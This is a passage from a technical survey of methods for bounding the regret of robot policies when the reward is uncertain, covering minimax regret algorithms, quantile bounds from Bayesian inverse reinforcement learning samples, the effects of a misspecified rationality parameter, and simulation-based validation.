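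An evaluator who already has a policy needs to solve only the subproblem, and only once, but this is the part that takes the most computation. The objective is not linear because it multiplies the unknown reward by the rival's unknown frequencies. Regan and Boutilier replace this product with the rival's value in each state and add a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, which is 1 if the rival takes that action. These variables force the value in each state to equal the return from one particular action. Without them, the optimiser could output a value that no policy achieves. The result is a mixed-integer program, which takes much longer to solve than a linear one.

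Ordinary planning avoids such programs by working backwards one step at a time. Here, that approach would let the reward function change between steps, so the robot would face a more harmful combination of rewards than any single objective allows. Rigter and colleagues report that their step-by-step method is exact when the uncertainties are independent. With linear rewards, the uncertainties are dependent because one weight for mud applies to every muddy cell.

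Regan and Boutilier also give a faster approximation, in which they let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values so that the subproblem becomes a linear program. They keep the reward function it selects and solve an ordinary planning problem for that function. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error of the approximation did not grow with the number of states. But the selected reward function may not be the worst one, so the result can understate the largest regret. An evaluator can therefore use the result to reject a policy but not to certify one. The optimum of the fractional program is a valid upper bound on the largest regret, but it can be very loose because the program allows values that no policy achieves.

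Their largest test involved two computer servers that share three units of resources, a problem with 90 states and ten actions. Each minimax regret calculation took less than three seconds with the approximation.

Both test problems also showed that choosing a policy may require little knowledge of the reward function. Regan and Boutilier repeatedly asked a simulated user whether one reward was above the midpoint of its possible range. They asked about uncertain rewards for state-action pairs that the current minimax policy or its strongest rival visited often. On the random problems, this reduced the minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, while the total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its original value. A strategy that always halved the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In the server problem, regret was almost zero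 after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the state-action pairs. The simulated users answered every question correctly, so these counts are optimistic for real people.

### Limiting the rivals

The subproblem is easier if the evaluator knows which rivals to consider. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one feasible reward function. Regret compares the evaluated policy with an optimal policy for the same reward function, so only nondominated policies need to be considered as rivals. For each such rival g, a small linear program finds the feasible reward function under which g has the greatest advantage over the evaluated policy. The largest of these advantages is the worst-case regret.

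In the mud and sand example, we only need to compare the coin-tossing robot with Y and Z, because X never costs less than Z when s ≤ m. The coin-tossing robot costs m + 4s, so its disadvantage is m − 2s against Y and 2s − m against Z. Both have a maximum of 1 in the triangle, the first at (m, s) = (1, 0) and the second at (1, 1).

On random problems with three to seven states, this method took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer program. The evaluator still has to find the nondominated policies first. Regan and Boutilier start with one policy that is optimal for some reward function and change its action in a single state. They then use a linear program to search for a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. If there is one, they solve the planning problem for that reward function and add its optimal policy to the set. The set is complete when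 no such reward function exists for any single-state change to any policy in it.

The size of the set depends much more on the number of unknown reward parameters than on the number of states. With a reward that depends on two attributes of the state, the average number of policies rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 as the number of states went from 4 to 64. With 64 states and more reward parameters, the averages were:

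| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

For larger problems, an incomplete set of policies may be enough. Let ε be the largest gap, over all feasible reward functions, between the true optimum and the best policy in the set. Comparing a policy only with those in the set underestimates its worst-case regret by at most ε, so adding ε gives an upper bound. If the evaluator also uses the incomplete set to choose a policy, that policy's worst-case regret is within 2ε of the minimum. With 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours on average, and each regret calculation then took under 0.4 seconds.

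That 2% came from a comparison with the exact answer, which an evaluator would not have. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier showed how to calculate ε itself with the same vertex argument. They divide the polytope into regions according to which policy in the set is best. Within each region, the best return from the set is linear and the true optimum is convex, so their difference is largest at a vertex of the region. The algorithm finds the vertex with the largest difference, adds the optimal policy for that vertex to the set, and repeats until ε is small enough.

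One test of this method used a model of a system that guides people with dementia through daily tasks such as washing their hands. A prompt may help the person but intrudes on their independence, and a caregiver has to say how to weigh the two. The model had 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 reward parameters. Keeping each regret calculation under one second meant using fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. When this set was fixed, the upper bound on regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at about 18% of its initial value. When the program used the ten seconds before each answer to discard policies that were no longer optimal for any reward function still possible and add new ones, the bound reached zero after about 60 questions.

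A regret bound holds only for the set of policies it was computed against. Suppose a new path gives the robot a policy with counts (1, 1). At costs (1, 1), this policy has a total cost of 2 and the coin-tossing robot's is still 5, so the coin-tosser's largest regret rises from 1 to 3, although its own policy and the possible costs haven't changed. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) therefore aims to learn each stakeholder's weights accurately, so they can be reused when the available transplant policies change. It shows that minimax regret can also be used to learn the weights accurately if the possible outcomes include every non-negative weight vector of length 1. The regret of choosing û when the true vector is u is then 1 − u·û, which is half the squared distance between them, so a regret of at most ε²/2 means the estimate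 is within ε of the truth.

### A bound that needs no planning

An evaluator who cannot solve even one planning problem can fix the rival in advance and use the demonstrator. The shortfall is then w·d, where d = μ(demonstrator) − μ(π) is the difference in feature counts. If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1,

w·d ≤ Σ |wᵢ| |dᵢ| ≤ (largest |dᵢ|) × Σ |wᵢ| = largest |dᵢ|.

Putting all the weight on the feature with the largest gap, with the same sign as the gap, turns both inequalities into equalities. This is the feature-count bound of Brown and Niekum, and it is an instance of the vertex argument. The shortfall is linear in the weights because the rival is fixed, and the weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a polytope with only 2k vertices, each with a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1.

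The shortfall leaves out the demonstrator's own regret, so the bound limits the policy's regret only if the demonstrator is optimal under the true reward function. The demonstrator's feature counts also have to be accurate. With γ = 0.95, the discounted count of a feature between 0 and 1 can range from 0 to 20, so its standard deviation across trajectories can be as high as 10. An average over 100 trajectories could then have a standard error of 1, and an error of that size in the largest gap would change the bound by 1.

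Even with perfect counts, the bound is usually loose. Suppose the demonstrator chose Z and the robot learned Y. The gaps are 2 for mud and −4 for sand, so the bound is 4, which is reached when sand costs 1 and mud costs 0. But someone with those preferences would have chosen X, which crosses no sand, so the demonstration rules out that reward function. If the costs are non-negative and sum to 1, Z is optimal only when the cost of sand, s, is between 1/3 and 1/2, and in this range Y's regret is at most 1. The bound is four times too high because it uses the demonstrator's feature counts but ignores what the choice of Z implies about the costs.

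### Deterministic policies and small sets of them

A hospital may not want a robot that chooses its actions at random, because it may have to test and approve each behaviour in advance, and staff need to know what the robot will do next. Requiring a deterministic policy raises the minimax regret and can also make the problem harder to compute. Mastin, Jaillet and Chin (2014), in *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, studied one-off choices among combinations, such as a route through a network, when each cost has a known range or there is a finite list of cost scenarios. Minimising the largest regret is NP-hard for most such problems if the answer has to be a single solution. If the answer may be a probability distribution over solutions, the regret problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the version with known costs can. When the possible costs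 form a general convex set, the problem is NP-hard even if randomising is allowed.

Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) found a similar difference for Markov decision processes, though for worst-case return rather than regret. When only the rewards are uncertain and a limited number of them can deviate from their expected values, there are efficient algorithms for randomised policies. However, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one reward, received at the end of the task, can deviate.

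*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to find the single policy with the smallest worst-case regret when the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes a state in which the policy chooses true or false, and each clause becomes one possible environment. If a choice satisfies the clause, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the task ends. Otherwise the agent moves on to the next variable, and it receives nothing if no choice satisfies the clause. The best return in every environment is 1, so a policy has zero regret in all of them exactly when its choices satisfy every clause. The environments differ in their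 transitions, not their rewards, so the proof does not directly cover an evaluator who knows the dynamics and is uncertain only about the objective.

Lutz and colleagues also consider a user who prepares k policies and picks the best one after learning which environment is real. They choose the k policies to minimise the largest regret. In the mud and sand example, preparing both Y and Z brings the regret to zero under all possible costs, compared with 2 for either policy alone and 1 for the coin toss.

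The KAPS algorithm finds the best set of k policies with an exact two-level search. The outer level divides the possible environments into k groups, and the inner level finds the best shared policy for each group. The inner search narrows down the policies by repeatedly requiring or forbidding a particular action in a particular state. At each stage, it calculates the best return still possible in each environment, as if every environment could have its own policy. If the regret is already too high in any environment, no shared policy under the same restrictions can do better there, so the algorithm discards all of those policies. The outer search can discard partial groupings because adding an environment to a group never lowers the group's minimax regret.

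The tests with a single policy covered 13 problems with 6 to 501 states and 5 to 20 possible environments, with a limit of five minutes per problem on a laptop. KAPS achieved the lowest regret on 11 of them, and a mixed-integer program had a regret 0.01 lower on the other two. KAPS proved that its answer was optimal on nine problems and the mixed-integer program on three. The largest relative difference was in a rescue task with 100 states, where the regret was 1.06 for KAPS and 9.28 for the mixed-integer program.

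The maintenance benchmark, in which the costs of repairing and replacing a machine are unknown, is the only one where only the rewards vary. On all three sizes of this benchmark, a much simpler method matched the proven optimum to the reported precision in about a second or less. This method computes the optimal policy for each possible reward function, evaluates each policy under all the other reward functions, and keeps the one with the smallest maximum regret. On a taxi problem where weather and passenger behaviour also varied, it had a regret of 21.3, compared with 12.5 for KAPS. Three versions of one benchmark are not much evidence, but an evaluator with a finite list of rewards has good reason to try the simple method first.

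Across the benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret more than adding any later one. It removed regret in a power-management task and in a grid world with holes in unknown places, and reduced it substantially in the others. KAPS took at most about 100 seconds per problem to find a pair of policies and prove it optimal, for maintenance problems with up to 501 states and for others with up to 100 possible cost combinations.

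These gains depend on learning the true objective before the robot starts, and demonstrations may not reveal it. But to choose between Y and Z, the user only needs to know whether the penalty for sand is less than half the penalty for mud. Y is the better policy if it is, and Z is better otherwise. A wrong answer can bring back a regret of up to 2.

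## Estimating quantile regret from demonstrations

The objective that gives a policy its largest regret may be one that hardly fits the demonstrations. An evaluator who has a reward posterior can discount such objectives and report quantile regret instead. An exact calculation of the quantile is possible only in very small problems, so Brown and Niekum estimate it from a sample of reward functions. Their algorithm takes the policy, the demonstrations, the decision process without its reward function, and three numbers: β, α and δ. It has four steps:

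1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Solve the planning problem for each one, and subtract the policy's return from the optimal return.
3. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th smallest regret, where k is somewhat larger than αN.

Trinh and colleagues use the same procedure with normalised regret in the second step.

### Drawing reward functions

The samples come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, the algorithm proposes slightly different reward weights, solves the planning problem for them and computes the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations. With a uniform prior, the walk moves to the new weights if their likelihood is higher. If it is lower, the walk moves with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old, and otherwise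 stays and counts the current weights again.

In the terrain example, the nurse's turn onto the detour had a likelihood of 0.63 if the white and red penalties are in the ratio 1:3, and 0.95 if the ratio is 1:9. A walk between these two reward functions always accepts a move from 1:3 to 1:9, but accepts the reverse only 66% of the time. In the long run, it spends 40% of its steps at 1:3 and 60% at 1:9, which are the posterior probabilities given by Bayes' rule. The walk never requires adding up probabilities over all possible reward functions.

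Brown and Niekum adapt the walk so that the absolute values of the weights always sum to 1. Each proposal goes through all pairs of features and shifts 0.01 of weight within each pair, in a random direction. In their grid-world tests, they ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 because those depend on the arbitrary starting point, and kept every 20th step after that. Getting these 495 reward functions requires solving 10,000 planning problems, although each problem starts from the previous solution and usually needs only a few more iterations. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces a later sampler, ValueWalk, which avoids most of this planning by sampling action values and calculating the rewards from them.

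### Reading off the bound

With 1,000 independent samples and α = 0.95, the obvious estimate of the quantile is the 950th smallest regret. This estimate is too low slightly more than half the time. An evaluator who wants to claim that the quantile is no higher than the reported number has to report a larger regret from the sample.

How far follows from the binomial distribution. Let q be the true quantile and Y_k the k-th smallest regret in the sample. Y_k is at least q exactly when no more than k − 1 of the N regrets lie below q. Each regret lies below q with probability α, so

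P(Y_k ≥ q) = Σ C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(N−i), with the sum over i from 0 to k − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The evaluator reports the smallest k for which this probability is at least 1 − δ. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the probability is about 94.0% for k = 961 and 95.6% for k = 962, so the bound is the 962nd value.

Brown and Niekum's formula gives the 961st:

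k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and the brackets mean rounding up. The square root is the standard deviation of the number of regrets below q, which is 6.9 here. The formula replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one, but that isn't why it gives 961. In the paper, the sum runs to k instead of k − 1. Lehmann and Paromau (2025), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, a paper on measuring how much machine-learning results vary between training runs, give the sum that stops one term earlier. With this correction, the −½ in the formula becomes +½, and the result is 962.

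Being off by one position in a list of 1,000 rarely matters, but the normal approximation can cause larger errors in small samples. With 30 samples and α = 0.95, Brown and Niekum's formula returns the largest of the 30. The chance that this value is at least q is only 79%, since all 30 regrets lie below q with probability 0.95³⁰ = 0.21. A companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), bounds the approximation error by 0.7655/√(Nα(1 − α)). For 1,000 samples, this guarantees only that the error is at most about 11 percentage points. A computer can evaluate the exact sum instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

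Regrets are often tied, because a policy that is optimal for many of the sampled reward functions has a regret of 0 under all of them. The probability that a regret lies strictly below q can then be less than α. The argument still works for any distribution, as *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) shows, and ties can only make the bound more conservative.

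### Risk over objectives, confidence over samples

The values α and 1 − δ are easy to confuse, since both are often 0.95. More computation can reduce only the sampling error, which 1 − δ covers. With a million independent samples, the bound would almost equal the posterior quantile. Only more information about the nurse's objective can change that quantile.

If the posterior is right, the true reward function behaves like one more independent draw, so its regret is equally likely to fall in any of the N + 1 gaps around the sorted sample. The probability that it lies at or below the k-th value is therefore k/(N + 1), which is 96.1% for 1,000 samples and k = 962. This is slightly above the nominal 95% because the evaluator chose a higher value from the sorted sample to protect against sampling error. Multiplying the 95% quantile level by the 95% confidence level, which gives about 90%, does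 not give the probability that the bound covers the true regret.

### How many samples

The most cautious choice is the largest regret in the sample, which is too low only if every sampled regret lies below q. For N independent samples, this happens with probability αᴺ. Keeping that probability at or below 0.05 requires at least 59 samples for α = 0.95, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485, and at least 299 for α = 0.99. With fewer samples, even the largest regret can't serve as an upper bound on q with 95% confidence. Engineers call this result Wilks' formula, and *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) uses it to decide how many measurements to take at a contaminated site. The formula also applies to the second-largest regret, which requires at least 93 samples for α = 0.95 and 473 for α = 0.99.

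The table gives the position of the exact 95% bound for several sample sizes:

| Independent samples | Position of the bound, α = 0.95 | Position of the bound, α = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 59 | none |
| 299 | 291 | 299 |
| 495 | 479 | 494 |
| 1,000 | 962 | 996 |
| 10,000 | 9,537 | 9,917 |

Small samples give valid but loose bounds. The largest of 59 regrets lies on average at the 98.3% point of the distribution, and the 9,537th smallest of 10,000 at the 95.4% point. If the regrets rise steeply in the tail, an evaluator can get a noticeably lower bound by drawing more samples.

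The standard bootstrap resamples the regrets already observed, so it cannot replace collecting more of them. Lehmann and Paromau point out that its intervals for extreme quantiles can never extend beyond the largest observed value, which is a serious limit in small samples.

These counts assume independent samples, and the steps of a random walk are not independent. *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2015) gives the usual correction for averages, the effective sample size:

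N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)),

where ρₜ is the correlation between samples t places apart. Suppose neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation falls to 0.81, 0.729 and so on at larger distances. The denominator is then 19, and 1,000 samples are worth about 53. That is fewer than 59, so even the largest of the 1,000 regrets might not support a 95% bound on the 0.95 quantile.

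Keeping every 20th step reduces the correlation between samples but may not remove it. With eight features and steps of 0.01, 20 accepted proposals typically change a weight by about 0.12, roughly the average size of a weight. The 495 samples from each of Brown and Niekum's runs may therefore carry less information than 495 independent samples, especially if the walk rejected many proposals.

An effective sample size for the mean can also mislead about the tail, where a walk may move more slowly. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) warns that this number does not carry over to other quantities and develops separate estimates for quantiles. An evaluator can approximate this by recording a 1 when regret exceeds the estimated quantile and a 0 otherwise, then calculating the effective sample size of that series. If the result is 200 for a run of 1,000, the bound should be roughly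 1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or 2.5 percentage points, above the 0.95 level, which means reporting the 976th value instead of the 962nd.

The binomial argument also requires choosing the policy before drawing the samples. If an evaluator uses the same samples to compare many policies and reports the lowest bound, part of the apparent improvement may be luck. Brown and Niekum's method for improving a policy runs this risk because it changes one action at a time and keeps whichever change lowers the bound most. Evaluating the final policy on a fresh set of sampled reward functions removes the problem. For a short list of policies, the evaluator can instead divide δ by the number of policies. With ten policies and 1,000 samples, δ becomes 0.005 and the bound moves only from the 962nd value to the 968th.

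### Tests in random grid worlds

A bound can be mathematically correct and still fail if the posterior is wrong, so Brown and Niekum tested theirs on problems with known rewards. They generated 200 worlds, each a 9 by 9 grid. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, each with a randomly drawn weight. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The discount factor was 0.9, there were nine possible starting cells, and the task never ended.

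In each world, they computed the optimal policy for the true weights and used it to generate 100-step demonstrations. They gave the algorithm only these demonstrations, then evaluated the policy that was optimal for the most probable reward function. Since the demonstrator made no mistakes, they set β (c in their notation) to 100.

They then measured coverage, the share of worlds in which the bound was at or above the true regret. The feature-count bound, which uses only the largest gap between the policy's and the demonstrator's feature counts, held in every world. The quantile bounds held in nearly every world and were much closer to the true regret. A bound that was always huge would also have perfect coverage, so distance from the true regret matters just as much.

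Coverage can look good because the evaluated policies are good. An optimal policy has a true regret of 0, so no bound can be too low. Brown and Niekum therefore made the optimal policy worse by choosing a wrong action in 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, the coverage of every bound except the 0.99 quantile fell as the policies got worse. After nine demonstrations, coverage stayed above 95% even for policies that were wrong in 64 cells. In one comparison after a single demonstration, the feature-count bound was four times further from the true regret than the loosest quantile bound.

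### Comparison with Hoeffding-style bounds

Earlier guarantees for learning from demonstration used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent trajectories can be from its true value when only the range of possible values is known. Syed and Schapire published a bound of this type in 2008, which also applies to a policy found by one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms. Brown and Niekum evaluated that policy in the 200 worlds with both methods. The table gives average upper bounds on regret, all at 95% confidence:

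| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.00 |

The Hoeffding-style bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so bringing it down to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations.

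The comparison is less dramatic than 0.94 against 142.59 suggests, because regret in these worlds cannot exceed 20. Every step earns between −1 and 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the return therefore lies between −10 and 10. The limit is in fact 10, since the absolute weights sum to 1 and two weights can never differ by more than that. An evaluator could write down 10 without watching any demonstrations. At one, five or nine demonstrations, the Hoeffding-style bound is higher than this and says nothing. By the published figures, it first falls below 10 after 204 demonstrations. (The formula in Brown and Niekum's appendix gives about 102 after one demonstration, not 142.59, and about 11,800 demonstrations to match the quantile bound. The conclusion is the same.)

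The methods also have different guarantees. Syed and Schapire's holds for every reward function that is linear in the features, with no prior and no model of the demonstrator's mistakes. Like the feature-count bound, it limits regret only if the demonstrator is optimal. The quantile bound is precise because it uses the known dynamics and what each demonstrated action implies about the reward, but it relies on the prior and on β. Both suited the test well, because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that the algorithm used as its prior, and the demonstrator was as reliable as β = 100 implied.

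If the posterior were exactly right and the 495 samples were independent, the expected coverage would be 96.4% (478/496) for the 0.95 quantile and 99.6% for the 0.99 quantile. The reported coverages of 0.98 and 1.00 are close to these values, which supports the algorithm under its own assumptions, but a nurse may not satisfy them.

### What a wrong β does

Brown and Niekum repeated the test with a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Raising the assumed β tightened the bounds. For values above 1 and up to 10, coverage stayed high and the bounds were tighter than the feature-count bound. The bounds were often below the true regret at β = 50, which is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier papers had used for expert demonstrators.

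The terrain example shows why this happens. Suppose the true penalties for white and red are in the ratio 1 to 9. From the first starting point, the nurse takes the detour 17 times out of 20 and absent-mindedly goes straight on the other 3 times. The evaluator initially considers the ratios 1 to 3 and 1 to 9 equally likely. Going straight on loses 0.58 under the true ratio but only 0.10 under the ratio 1 to 3. With β = 50, a mistake that loses 0.58 is almost impossible, so the three mistakes become overwhelming evidence for the ratio 1 to 3.

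The last column gives the 0.95 quantile of regret for a robot that takes the shortcut from the second starting point, where its true regret is 0.38.

| Assumed β | Choices counted | Probability of the true ratio | 0.95 quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | all 20 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 5 | one of each kind | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 50 | all 20 | below 0.0001 | 0 |
| 50 | one of each kind | below 0.0001 | 0 |

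With β = 50, the evaluator would certify the wrong route as optimal, and more posterior samples would only make that result look more precise. Rescaling the reward cannot compensate for the wrong β here because the weights have a fixed sum.

The rows with one choice of each kind show the effect of removing duplicate state-action pairs. Brown and Niekum do this in their implementation because they found that the likelihood is sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others. Removing duplicates protects against treating a habit as independent evidence, but it also gives three mistakes the same weight as 17 correct choices. In this example, that lowers the probability of the true ratio from 0.75 to 0.17.

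Later work also mostly finds that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested every combination of four true and four assumed values of β in grid worlds, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than they really were, and slight underestimates were generally better than overestimates. The paper measured the probability the learner gave to the best action, not the coverage of a regret bound. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) did measure regret and found that it stayed close to the level achieved with the true β when β was underestimated, although the inferred reward function was less accurate. In its simulations, fitting β to the person's feedback gave an estimate close to the true value.

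But a low β is not always cautious, because it keeps the posterior close to the prior. Suppose the prior gives the ratio 1 to 9 a probability of 3%, and the nurse turns off all 20 times. With β = 5, the posterior probability of this ratio rises to 99%, and the 0.95 quantile of the shortcut's regret is 0.38. With β near 0, the probability stays at 3% and the quantile is 0. Underestimating β is safe only when the prior gives enough weight to the objectives under which the policy does badly.

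### Mistakes that no β describes

In the Boltzmann model, a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses. A demonstrator who errs at random, like the one in Brown and Niekum's test, does not follow this pattern, and a person with a systematic bias may be even further from it. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of bias and compared a learner that knew the kind of bias with one that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases did. Some biases made the reward easier to infer when the learner knew about them.

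In one of its examples, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one farther away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. This error is harmful for a regret bound because it makes a robot that goes to the nearby reward appear to have little regret.

Skalse and Abate's (2022) theoretical paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model of behavior before the inferred reward leads to wrong conclusions. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concludes that a very slight departure can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. But a large error in the reward function may leave a particular policy's regret almost unchanged, so an evaluator has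 to test the policy and task in question.

A single β may also be too simple even for a person who roughly fits the model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) studies people who compare the outputs of language models, and criticises methods that set one reliability level for everyone or for a whole situation. Such methods give less weight to every answer in a situation that invites bias, including answers from people who avoided it. The paper lets reliability vary with each response. An evaluator could assume a lower β for the nurse's recordings from a hurried shift, or for movements that are hard to control.

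The likelihood has another bias that does not depend on human error. In their companion paper, Brown and Niekum report that it tends to favour shaped rewards, which give feedback along the way, over sparse ones, which reward only the result. Suppose the only reward is 0.5 for reaching a goal ten steps away, with a discount factor of 0.9. Wasting two steps then lowers the return by 0.03, and with β = 5 and two available actions, the model gives the better action a probability of 54%. If the same mistake lowers the return by 0.2 under a shaped reward, that probability is 73%. After ten such correct choices, the shaped reward is about 20 times as likely as the sparse one, although the same actions are best under both. If the nurse cares only about the patient's final position, the posterior may give her real objective too little weight.

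### A validation routine

An evaluator can measure coverage only on simulated nurses, because the real nurse's objective is unknown. The evaluator chooses a reward function, simulates demonstrations in the robot's environment, runs the whole procedure on them, and checks whether the bound is at least as high as the true regret. The simulations should match the real data in their number of demonstrations and starting points. Repeating the check for many reward functions gives the coverage.

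The first run should use the model's own assumptions, with reward functions drawn from the prior and demonstrators who follow the Boltzmann model with the assumed β. Coverage should then be close to k/(N + 1). If it is clearly lower, the fault lies in the code or the sampler, because the simulated data satisfy the model's assumptions. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) reports this kind of test on an unrelated problem, with 4,096 simulated cases. It compares the nominal probability of a region with the share of cases in which the region contains the true parameters. It does this at every probability level, since a posterior may be calibrated at 50% but not at 95%.

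Such a test can expose a poor approximation to the posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared three methods in 100 random grid worlds with the correct β. A well-calibrated method's 90% intervals should contain the true reward of about 90% of the states. The share was 88.8% for ValueWalk, which uses MCMC, and 90.1% for QVIRL, the faster approximation that the paper proposes. It was 52.1% for AVRIL, an older approximation. In a smaller test, AVRIL's uncertainty almost vanished for eight of nine states at one setting and hardly changed from the prior at another. An evaluator who sampled rewards from a posterior with so little uncertainty would miss the highest regrets.

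Good intervals for individual rewards do not guarantee a good estimate of the tail of regret. QVIRL matched ValueWalk on the intervals, but its policy did worse when both methods optimised the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions. Evaluated under ValueWalk's posterior, QVIRL's policy scored 49.7 and ValueWalk's scored 62.1, on a scale where 0 is the true return of a random policy and 100 is that of the optimal policy. The evaluator should therefore measure the coverage of the regret bound directly.

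The same experiment shows that an evaluation based on a sound posterior can reject a perfect policy. The policy that was optimal under the true reward, and so had zero regret, scored −4.1 in the worst 10%. The demonstrations included at most 25 of the 64 states, and this policy did not avoid the unfamiliar ones. An evaluator should record both the coverage of the bounds and how far they lie above the true regret, because a high bound may mean only that there were too few demonstrations.

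After the basic test, the evaluator can change the demonstrator while leaving the inference as it is:

| Simulated demonstrator | Question for the test |
| --- | --- |
| Boltzmann, with β from a tenth to ten times the assumed value | Which errors in β push coverage below the target? |
| Best action 80% of the time, otherwise random | Do costly slips make bad policies look good? |
| Plans only a few steps ahead | Does a systematic bias hide regret? |
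| Repeats the same route out of habit | Does repetition make the posterior too narrow? |

Real recordings can help narrow the range of β, for example if the nurse repeats a task whose best solution everyone agrees on. If coverage is acceptable for β = 2 and β = 5 but poor for β = 50, and the recordings cannot rule out a low value, the evaluator should use the lower values and accept looser bounds. The evaluator could also compute the bound for several values of β and report the highest bound.

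The number of simulations limits what the evaluator can conclude. Even if all 200 simulations succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If a bound's true coverage is 95%, the coverage measured in 200 simulations has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a measurement of 88% would be alarming but 93% would not. The evaluator should also report coverage separately for good and bad policies, and for different kinds of objective. Overall coverage of 95% could mean that the bound always fails for one nurse in twenty, such as those who care most about noise.

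The remaining check is whether the random walk on the real data covers the whole posterior. Suppose 10% of the posterior probability belongs to a separate group of reward functions under which the policy has a regret of 5, and the walk never reaches that group. The reported 0.95 quantile then describes only the other 90%, and the sorted list doesn't show that anything is missing. Running several walks from widely separated starting weights makes this failure easier to detect. The R-hat statistic, which *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* improves, compares the variation between walks with the variation within each one and should be very close to 1. The evaluator should calculate it for the regrets as well as the weights. If one walk gives a bound of 0.4 and another gives 5, the sampler has to run longer or take different steps before either bound can be trusted.

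## Estimating regret when the optimal policy cannot be computed

In a grid of 81 cells, a computer can solve the planning problem for every sampled reward function and subtract the policy's return from the exact optimum. It cannot do this for a video game played from screen images, or for a language model with more possible answers than any program could list. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that training an Atari agent for a single reward function took more than ten hours on a graphics processor. A 95% confidence bound on the 0.95 quantile requires 59 samples, which would take about 25 days at that rate, and 1,000 samples would take more than a year. Each run would also produce a good policy without proving that it was optimal.

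### Substitutes for the optimum

The evaluator has to compare the policy with something weaker than the optimum. One option is to train a policy for each sampled reward function and accept that training will stop short of the optimum. Keeping a fixed pool of policies and using the highest scorer for each reward function takes less computation. Using a single trusted baseline takes the least, but it shows only whether the new policy is worse than the baseline, not how far either falls short of the optimum.

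Suppose the highest possible return is 10, the best policy anyone has found earns 8, and the evaluated policy earns 7. The estimated regret is 1, but the true regret is 3. If a random policy earns 0, normalised regret looks like 0.125 when it is really 0.3. In general,

true regret = estimated regret + (optimal return − comparator's return),

and the term in brackets is never negative. Apart from sampling noise, a substitute can therefore only understate regret. A high estimate is a reason to reject a policy, but a low one does not certify it.

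The error can also change which policy looks safer, because training falls further short under some reward functions than under others:

| | Optimal return | Best return found | Return of P | Return of Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| R2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The true worst-case regret is 3 for policy P and 2.5 for policy Q. Estimating regret against the best returns found, rather than the optimal returns, lowers P's worst-case regret to 2 and leaves Q's at 2.5, which reverses their ranking. Mean regret avoids this reversal because the comparator's mean return is the same for both policies and cancels when they are compared.

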